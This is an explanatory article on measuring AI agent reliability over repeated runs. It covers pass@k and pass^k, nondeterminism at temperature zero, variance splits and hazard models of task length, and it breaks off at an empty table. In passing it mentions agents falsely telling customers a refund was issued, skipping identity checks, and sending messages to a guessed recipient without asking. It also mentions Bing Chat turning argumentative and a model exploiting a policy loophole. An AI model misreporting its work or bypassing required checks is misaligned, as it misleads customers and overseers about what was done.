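# Measuring the reliability of AI agents over repeated runs: decay, variance, graceful degradation and collapse

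## What does it mean to say that an agent is reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model writes an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers. An agent's reliability is how well it keeps doing its job over repeated use, as distinct from whether it can do the job at all. Engineers have measured the reliability of aircraft, power stations and ordinary software for decades, but the measures for agents are only a few years old, and several with the same name count different things.

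### One refund request

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund. The shop's agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. The tools let the model verify the customer's identity, look up the refund policy, issue the refund and send a confirmation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a request much like this one to explain how to test an agent.

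The *task* is the request together with the criteria for success. A *run* is one attempt at the task from start to stop (also called a trial, episode or rollout), and the *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of actions and results in that run. A *grader* scores the run. Anthropic's example, which involves a customer refund, has four graders. The first checks the database to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The second checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than 100. The third sets a limit of ten turns, and the fourth is a language model that assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The database check matters because an agent can tell the customer that a refund is on its way when none exists.

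Evaluators have to decide how to combine these scores. Suppose the agent pays the right sum to the right person but takes eleven turns, too many to pass one of the graders. The run fails if every grader must pass, but it may well succeed if only a weighted total has to reach a threshold. Every reliability figure for an agent depends on a choice like this.

An agent's *pass rate* is the share of its runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the policy allows the refund, the agent's pass rate on that task is 60%. Two customers with the same claim can get opposite answers.

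### The engineer's definition

Software engineers define reliability as the probability that software operates without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, takes this definition from the American standard of 1991. Lyu also allows the period to be measured in program runs or transactions instead of clock time. For the shop, the natural unit is one customer request.

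Three things must be specified before this kind of probability has a value. The first is what counts as a *failure*. For Lyu, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service, while a *fault* is the bug that causes it. The second is the *operational profile*, which lists what people ask the system to do and the probability of each request. The third is the set of *operating conditions* under which the probability applies. For the refund agent, these would include the model version, the tools, the policy in force and the languages customers write in.

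The operational profile does more work than one might expect. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the calculation for a simple program that either fails on a given input or does not. Adapted to an agent, which may fail on some runs and succeed on others, it reads

$$P(\text{failure on the next request}) = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of traffic that request type $x$ makes up and $f(x)$ is the agent's chance of failing on it. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the agent fail on 2% of plain requests, 10% of requests without a receipt and 40% of disputes. A shop whose traffic splits 80/15/5 between these types sees a failure on 5.1% of requests. A shop with a 40/30/30 split sees 15.8%. The chance of handling twenty requests in a row without a failure is about 35% at the first shop and 3% at the second, with exactly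 the same agent.

Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, which found that about a third of the observed faults would each surface, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of bugs is therefore a poor measure of reliability, and so is the number of hard test questions an agent gets wrong.

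### Why the definition does not yet fit agents

Rabanser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, argue that all three of these things are still unsettled for agents.

Failure is ambiguous, so competent evaluators could calculate different failure rates from the same runs. An agent can reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route. In one example, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder and no harm followed, but anyone who guessed a reference could get in the same way. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a customer-service test and so failed the task as written, although the customer got a better result. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count an agent as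 behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a human. A grader that looks for a processed refund would mark the same run as a failure.

An agent with a web browser may meet pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, so it has no fixed set of demands, or operational profile, to average over. Its operating conditions also change with the surrounding software, the data and users' habits. Rabanser and colleagues therefore present their metrics as "a working operationalization" that researchers can compute today to compare agents, while the formal groundwork is missing. They note that software reliability engineering also began with defect counts and developed its mathematical models later. Their metrics also cover more than the classical definition. They measure whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether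 it withstands changed conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how bad its failures are.

Zhao argues instead that a language model is still software and the old concepts still apply unchanged. Only the modelling gets harder, because a task may span several turns, judges make mistakes and one conversation can affect the next. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) offers one proposal for this modelling. It divides the incoming work into groups by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, and estimates each group's share from a usage log. It gives the uncertainty about those shares as an interval, which narrows as the log grows.

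Much of this disagreement depends on which agent one has in mind. A shop that has handled refunds for years has the log and can define a wrong refund. Nobody has anything comparable for a general assistant with free use of the web. The Princeton objection also applies strongly to benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark average usually weights every task equally, which amounts to an operational profile that probably no user has. Even if a shop does everything right, its figure is valid only for a limited time, and Pan and colleagues would have it retest the affected parts whenever the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow changes.

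### Why identical runs differ

Why would an agent approve a refund in Monday's run and deny the same refund in Tuesday's if the task, model and scaffold are the same?

The best-known cause of variation between runs is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so one would expect the same text every time.

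In practice the text can still change because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the machine adds first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this affects the output. Servers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the software chooses its order of addition according to the shape of the computation. A different batch can therefore shift the scores of the candidate tokens very slightly, which changes the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied. In a blog post, the developer Simon Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that varying server load is the main reason hosted models give varying answers (Willison (2025)). *Understanding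 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics processors could also change the output at temperature zero, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver versions and library updates as causes.

Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, but this makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, LMSYS's own serving software. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't make that choice.

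A single changed token may only swap one synonym for another in a single answer, but in an agent it can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call feeds into every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) confirms that coding agents still vary from run to run at temperature zero.

Results can also vary between runs for reasons outside the model. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave their agents live web search for a third of the tasks, where pages and search results can change between runs. They limited the other tasks to local files to avoid variation from the network. Customer-service tests often use a second language model to play the customer, and it may give the order number immediately in one run and leave it out in another. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of language-model graders, so the same trajectory could pass once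 and fail the next time it is graded. Even a perfectly consistent agent would look inconsistent if its simulated customers or grader varied between runs.

### Three kinds of decay

Papers on reliability are full of falling curves, and what a fall means depends on the horizontal axis.

Some curves plot success against the number of repetitions, k. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). The same calculation gives 24% for five runs and under 6% for ten. The agent is identical on the first run and the tenth. The probability falls because more runs have to succeed, just as ten heads in a row are less likely than three. A curve over k falls for any agent that sometimes fails on tasks it can do, so the fall is not evidence that the agent has got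 worse.

Other curves plot reliability against task length. Khanal and colleagues group tasks by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours, and their *reliability decay curve* shows pass^k for each group with k held fixed. A fall in this curve is evidence about the agent, or at least about longer tasks. The corresponding classical concept is the *hazard*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, an agent completes 50 steps without failing about 61% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

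Decay can also mean that an agent gets worse with time in use, handling the same sort of request less well in September than it did in March. Lyu observes that software does not wear out, though it can lose reliability when its use changes abruptly or when someone modifies it badly. Much the same is true of a refund agent that starts each request with an empty memory. But if an agent keeps notes, files or a long conversation, these can go bad, sometimes within hours. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat became argumentative and declared feelings for its users during long conversations in 2023, until Microsoft limited conversation length.

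Titles are a poor guide to which of these a study measured. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests for accelerating degradation by comparing accuracy in the first and last thirds of single trajectories. That test concerns task length, although the title suggests a study of agents over months in service.

### Variance and graceful degradation

Two further terms cause trouble because each has two meanings in this literature.

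Two agents can each attempt the same ten tasks many times and have the same 60% pass rate, but differ in reliability. Suppose the first always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four, while the second has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. All of the first agent's variance is *between-task*, because its success probability differs across tasks but repeating a task never changes the result. All of the second agent's variance is *within-task*, because its success probability is the same for every task but results vary between attempts. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both, so you can't tell the agents apart from a pooled list of passes and failures. A shop using the first agent could send the four kinds of request it always fails to a human and trust it with the rest, but the second agent has no safe subset of tasks. The chance of five successes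 in five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks, is 60% for the first agent and about 8% for the second.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) expresses the split as an *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The same statistic can answer other questions if the groups are defined differently. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it within each task to separate real differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise, and warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks would make differences between tasks look like differences between configurations. The *variance amplification factor* of Khanal and colleagues divides the variance of pass rates across long tasks by the variance across short ones. It therefore compares tasks, although its name might suggest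 that it measures how erratic the agent is.

"Graceful degradation" is equally ambiguous. Khanal and colleagues use it to mean partial completion. They split each task into three to six weighted subtasks, and the *graceful degradation score* is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completed correctly. One programming task gives 0.25 for finding the cause of a database problem, 0.35 for a repair that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the supplied tests. A run that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80, but would count as zero in a plain pass rate.

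Rabanser and colleagues use "graceful degradation" in the older engineering sense, for a system that loses only a little performance when conditions turn bad. They inject faults such as failed tool calls and divide the pass rate under faults by the pass rate without them, capping the ratio at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio counts only complete successes, so an agent can score well on it and poorly on a measure that credits partial completion. For example, a refund agent that retries a payment tool after a timeout may pass almost as often with faults as without them, yet complete none of the subtasks in the runs it fails.

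## How often does an agent succeed every time it repeats a task?

Some jobs need an agent to succeed every time, while others need it to succeed only once. A shop needs every refund paid correctly, but a programmer who asks an agent for five versions of a patch can test them all and keep one that works. The measure that suits the programmer is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The shop needs *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), introduced earlier, which is the probability that all k runs succeed, also averaged over tasks. Both equal the ordinary pass rate at k = 1, but pass@k, unlike pass^k, rises as k grows.

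Pass@k came into use around 2021 with models that write code, because unit tests can pick out the one program that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has one chance with each customer. It is easy to write pass@8 for pass^8, but readers can usually spot the mistake from the numbers, because pass@8 can't be lower than the pass rate.

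### Estimating pass^k from ten runs

Evaluators don't know an agent's true chance of success on a task. They run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate both measures from the counts. The estimators that Yao and colleagues give are

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

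where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The pass^k formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. The pass@k formula takes away the share that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent runs one task ten times and we want to estimate pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten. If the agent succeeded eight times, only one of the 45 choices contains only successes, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Nine successes give 9/45, or 20%, and ten give 100%. If the agent's true chance of success on each run is 80%, the true pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The last column below shows how often each result would occur at that rate.

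| Successes in ten runs | Estimate of pass^8 | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30.2% |
| 9 | 20% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 10.7% |

None of the possible estimates is close to the true value of 16.8%, but their average, weighted by how likely each one is, equals it. The estimator is therefore right on average, but it is very noisy on a single task, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Averaging over 115 tasks like this one reduces the standard deviation to about 3 points.

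Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power overestimates, on average, the chance that an agent succeeds eight times in a row. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. Eight successes in ten runs give exactly this figure, which is much closer than the 2.2% estimate, but nine successes give 43% and ten give 100%. These lucky results raise the average over all possible results to 28.7%, and adding more tasks doesn't remove the error.

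Many benchmarks run each task exactly k times (n = k), so their estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded.

### Same pass rate, different pass^k

Of the two earlier agents with a 60% pass rate, one always solves the same 60% of tasks and the other has a 60% chance on every task. Most real agents probably fall between them, so the table also includes a mixed agent that always solves 30% of the tasks, has a 60% chance on another 50%, and never solves the remaining 20%.

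| Agent | Pass rate | Pass^3 | Pass^8 | Pass^k for very large k | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 60% | 40.8% | 30.8% | 30% | 80.0% |
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 21.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 99.9% |

The agent most likely to succeed in all eight runs (pass^8) is the least likely to succeed in at least one of them (pass@8). A shop would want the agent in the top row, but a programmer who can test five patches and use any that works would want the one in the bottom row.

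The pattern follows from a short calculation. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of success on task $i$, and let the runs be independent. Pass^k is the average of $p_i^k$ over the tasks. For k = 2 this is an average of squares, and an average of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

$$\text{pass}^2 = (\text{pass rate})^2 + \text{between-task variance}$$

For the agent that always solves the same tasks, this is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. For the agent with equal chances the variance is zero, which leaves 0.36. A variance is never negative, so pass^2 can't fall below the square of the pass rate. The same holds for larger k because the curve $p^k$ bends upwards (mathematicians know the general result as Jensen's inequality):

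$$\text{pass}^k \;\geq\; (\text{pass rate})^k$$

The two sides are equal only when every task is equally hard for the agent. Pass^k also can't exceed the pass rate, since succeeding k times includes succeeding once.

As k grows, $p_i^k$ shrinks towards zero for every task the agent ever fails and stays at 1 for the rest, so pass^k levels off at the share of tasks the agent never fails. No experiment reaches that limit. An agent that completes a task 95% of the time will succeed in all of three runs about 86% of the time and in all of ten runs about 60% of the time, so a perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence that it never fails the task.

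### Results on benchmarks

In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% pass rate has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. That figure is correct for one task, or for many equally hard tasks, but it can be wrong for a real benchmark, where some tasks are harder than others.

*τ-bench* provided the first answer. In its tests, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an online shop or an airline, and the grader checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. On the 115 shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, had a pass rate of 61.2% and a pass^8 below 25%. They ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer wording the same request differently.

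The in-car assistant benchmark CAR-bench gives an agent 58 tools and requires it to follow 19 policies. Some of its tasks are ordinary requests. In others, the request is ambiguous or the benchmark has removed a tool the agent needs, and the agent should admit it can't comply. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 three times on each task. For programming, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects.

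| Agent | Runs (k) | Pass rate | Measured pass^k | Pass^k if all tasks were equally hard (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench shop | 8 | 61.2% | under 25% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, CAR-bench | 3 | 75.6% | 59.9% | 43.2% |
| GLM-5.2, CAR-bench | 3 | 71.9% | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

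The equal-difficulty figure is far too low in every row. GPT-5.5 has almost exactly the same pass rate as Anthropic's example, but it succeeded on all three runs for about 60% of tasks instead of 43%. These agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. Some of the consistent failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, because an agent fails every run if the test rejects every correct answer. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions.

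A higher pass rate doesn't guarantee a higher pass^k. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on a single run but lower over three. I wouldn't read too much into this comparison, because the margins are only about 3 to 4 points and Wu and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.5 at medium.

The two coding agents can't be compared directly because they ran in different scaffolds. Devstral-2 kept 77% of its pass rate over five runs in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, while DeepSWE-preview kept only 45% in a richer one called R2E-Gym (our arithmetic). When the researchers put Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym as well, its pass rate dropped to about 35% and its results became more erratic. Five attempts added 24.9 points to that rate at temperature 0, compared with 12.7 points in nano-agent at the model's usual temperature.

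*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer comparison. It ran 14 models three times per task in a single scaffold. Its 161 general tasks involve services such as email, calendars and customer records, and a run passes if its weighted score reaches 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass@3, each passing 80.8% of these tasks at least once, but Opus passed 70.8% on all three runs and Gemini passed 55.9%. Each model therefore passed 130 tasks at least once, but Opus failed at least one run on 16 of them and Gemini on 40 (our arithmetic). The newer Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.2% on all three runs.

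Settings can also change pass^3 a lot. Gemini's fell from 55.9% to 32.3% with a low reasoning budget, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed between low and high. When Ye and colleagues gave each call to the simulated services a 60% chance of an error or a delay, Opus 4.6's pass@3 stayed near 77%, but its pass^3 dropped to 56.5%. The agent could usually work around the faults in at least one of three runs, but less often in all three.

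### Can extra instructions make an agent consistent?

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to raise pass^3 without retraining the model. Their system, TRACE, gives the agent written advice based on its earlier successes and failures. With this advice, GPT-5.5 went from 59.9% to 94.5% on CAR-bench. However, the advice came from runs on those same tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well TRACE would work on new ones.

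The benchmark's organisers also tested it on 30 hidden tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. Without the advice, the model had a pass rate of 60.0% and a pass^3 of 50.0%. The advice raised pass^3 to 70.0%, at a cost of 72% more tokens per run. The published percentages translate into task counts (our arithmetic):

| 30 hidden tasks, three runs each | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
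|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with advice | 21 | 4 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues present their method as a way to make existing ability dependable. On the hidden tasks, the number the model never solved fell from ten to five, while the number it solved only some of the time fell by one. That looks more like new ability than new consistency, although 30 tasks are too few to be sure. Pass^k can't be used to distinguish the two, because it rises with either. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate them with an outcome consistency score, which is highest when an agent always succeeds at a task or always fails it.

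Agents fail the same task on every run often enough to matter. In one *Claw-Eval* task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people named Zhang, so the agent should ask which one is meant. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three runs because they picked a Zhang and sent the message without asking.

### Why computer-use agents succeed only sometimes

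In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to find out why agents are inconsistent. Their agents operate a desktop computer using screenshots, clicks and typing, on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. They call a task *consistently solved* if every run succeeds, *inconsistently solved* if only some do, and *never solved* if none does. One strong agent, GPT-5 in a scaffold called Agent S3, attempted each task ten times. It consistently solved about 36% of the tasks and solved about 78% at least once. By our arithmetic, it inconsistently solved about 42% and never solved about 22%, so its results varied on more than half of the tasks it solved at least once.

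For the experiments, they switched to three runs per task. They changed one condition at a time and compared the same tasks before and after. Their main statistic is the number of tasks that became consistently solved minus the number that stopped being consistently solved. They used McNemar's test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

To test whether randomness in the model caused the inconsistency, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used serving software whose output doesn't depend on other customers' requests, which avoids the problem described earlier. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the open model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three models still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the input must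 have differed, presumably because of small changes on the screen.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how sensitive agents are to cosmetic changes in the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by about 4 points, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed. Having the agent write a plan once and reuse it on every run did not reliably improve results.

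Ambiguous instructions mattered more. The team used a language model to rewrite each task to spell out what the grader would check, such as an exact file name. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions and let the agent try again up to five times after a failure. Some agents were told only that they had failed, while others also received a short explanation from a simulated user.

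| Pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

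Clarification helped all three models on this measure, but its effect on consistency differed. Claude's pass rate rose by 2.9 points and its pass^3 by 6.1, so it became more consistent. GPT-5's pass rate rose by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2, so most of its gain came from a higher pass rate. For Kimi, the gap between the two measures widened.

A more basic problem with these gains is that the rewritten instructions came from the grading script, which real users don't have. Some of the apparent unreliability in the original runs may come from agents saving good files under names the grader didn't expect. The retries also relied on the grader to signal when the agent had failed. A deployed agent may not get such a signal. For example, a shop would often learn of a wrong refund only when the customer complained.

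The last two rows of the table show results from a test of whether agents are erratic because they choose a different strategy each time. After several runs of a task, a language model compared the successes with the failures and wrote a plan for the next runs. Two rounds of this raised GPT-5 from 57.6% to 65.1%. Kimi gained about 4 points, and Claude got worse after the first round, then recovered most of the loss. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect Claude got worse because it tends to solve tasks by writing code. The comparison relied on descriptions of what changed on the screen, and much of what code does never appears there.

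## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

An agent has ten chances to fail whether it must succeed on ten runs in a row or get ten steps right within one run. Each run starts afresh, but each step after the first starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind. How quickly success falls with task length depends on how earlier steps affect later ones. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about this effect, sometimes from the same data.

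### The simplest model

Suppose every step of a task succeeds with probability r, whatever happened before, and a single failed step ruins the task. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = r^H$$

This is *geometric decay*, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. The hazard, defined earlier, is 1 − r at every step. The *half-life* is the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to 50%. More generally, the length at which an agent succeeds at a rate s is

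$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln r}$$

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 80% success | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. When a model's per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a single-step test rises by less than one point, but its half-life becomes about ten times longer.

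Both assumptions can fail. An agent can recover from a failed step, for example by running the tests and fixing its own bug, and a step late in a long task may be harder than the first one.

### Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. For each agent, it fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined likewise. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

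Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the 99% horizon would be under a minute.

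Part of Ord's case for an exponential curve is that it fits METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. The model also offers an explanation for why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A constant hazard would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake.

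The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, never fitted the data perfectly. It implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the measured horizon was 15. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons across their AI models, while the half-life model gives a factor of 3.1. The fit was even worse for people. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and still on more than 20% at twelve hours, where a constant hazard would mean 6%.

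### Rising and falling hazards

The standard way to let a hazard change over time is the Weibull curve, which adds one number, the shape k. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{(t/T_{50})^k}$$

The hazard stays constant during the task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The table compares three hypothetical agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

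| | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Constant (k = 1) | Rising (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 74% | 84% | 92% |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% horizon | 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3 seconds | 52 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 6.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

An agent whose hazard falls as a task goes on tends to fail early or not at all. This helps on long tasks, but it means that even a short task carries a real risk of failure.

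The last row gives a quick test of whether the hazard is constant. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on the original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is 10.7, whereas a constant hazard would give a ratio of 3.1 and an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes (our arithmetic). The two horizons aren't independent measurements, because METR reads both off the same fitted curve, and their ratio only reflects how shallow that curve is.

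In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. The value was usually around 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. Ord found Opus 4.5 puzzling because the wide gap between its horizons suggested a k closer to the human value, but its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. He tentatively attributed this to noisy data.

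The choice of curve matters most at high success rates, which a business would care about most. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

An average over tasks of unequal difficulty can look like a falling hazard even if no single task has one. This can happen when an agent fails at a constant rate of 1% of steps on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and half the tasks of every length are easy.

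| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 51% |
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 41% |
| 40 | 67% | 0.01% | 33% |

The average success rate falls by about half over the first ten steps but by only about a fifth over the next ten. The decline slows because the remaining successes are mostly easy tasks, which carry less risk of failure, and not because the agent has improved. The 50% horizon is 4.9 times the 80% horizon, although either kind of task alone would give a ratio of 3.1.

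Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if a logistic curve like METR's has a 50% horizon at least four times its 80% horizon, the tasks behind it could all have constant hazards. If the ratio is more than four, they could also all have rising hazards, or all have falling ones. Opus 4.5's ratio is 10.7, so all three are possible, and we can't tell from its horizons alone whether it becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

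Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as to complete a 30-minute task in both of two runs, because each involves the same 60 minutes of risk. This holds at every level of difficulty, so it also holds on average, provided hard tasks are equally common at both lengths. The agent is less likely to complete the long task if the hazard rises, because the second half is then riskier than a fresh start, and more likely to complete it if the hazard falls.

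Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the original release, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising hazard, because the agents did better on two short runs than a constant or falling hazard would allow. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the ordinary 50% horizon in the original release was about 2.3 times the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. A constant hazard would make it four times that length.

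This falls well short of proving that agents deteriorate as they work. If runs of the same task tend to share their outcome for some other reason, such as a nearly deterministic model, the hazard appears to rise when it doesn't. In METR's newer release, the effect disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would take. A task that takes a person twice as long may also be more than twice as hard for an agent from the first minute. AI assistants did much of the derivation in Zhao's single-author preprint, and Zhao then checked it. The preprint's negative result is more secure than the rest, and it implies that settling the question requires varying the length of the same task.

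### 396 tasks in four groups

Khanal and colleagues did not do that, but they ran the largest study of task length with repeated runs described here. They built 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of three domains (software engineering, web research and document processing) and four lengths. Ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds: a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and the same loop with a notepad. Of 23,760 planned runs, 23,392 finished.

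The paper defines its reliability decay curve as a plot of pass^k, but the published curves show the ordinary pass rate. The table below gives results for the plain scaffold. We calculated the last column and use it later.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Fourth power of first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
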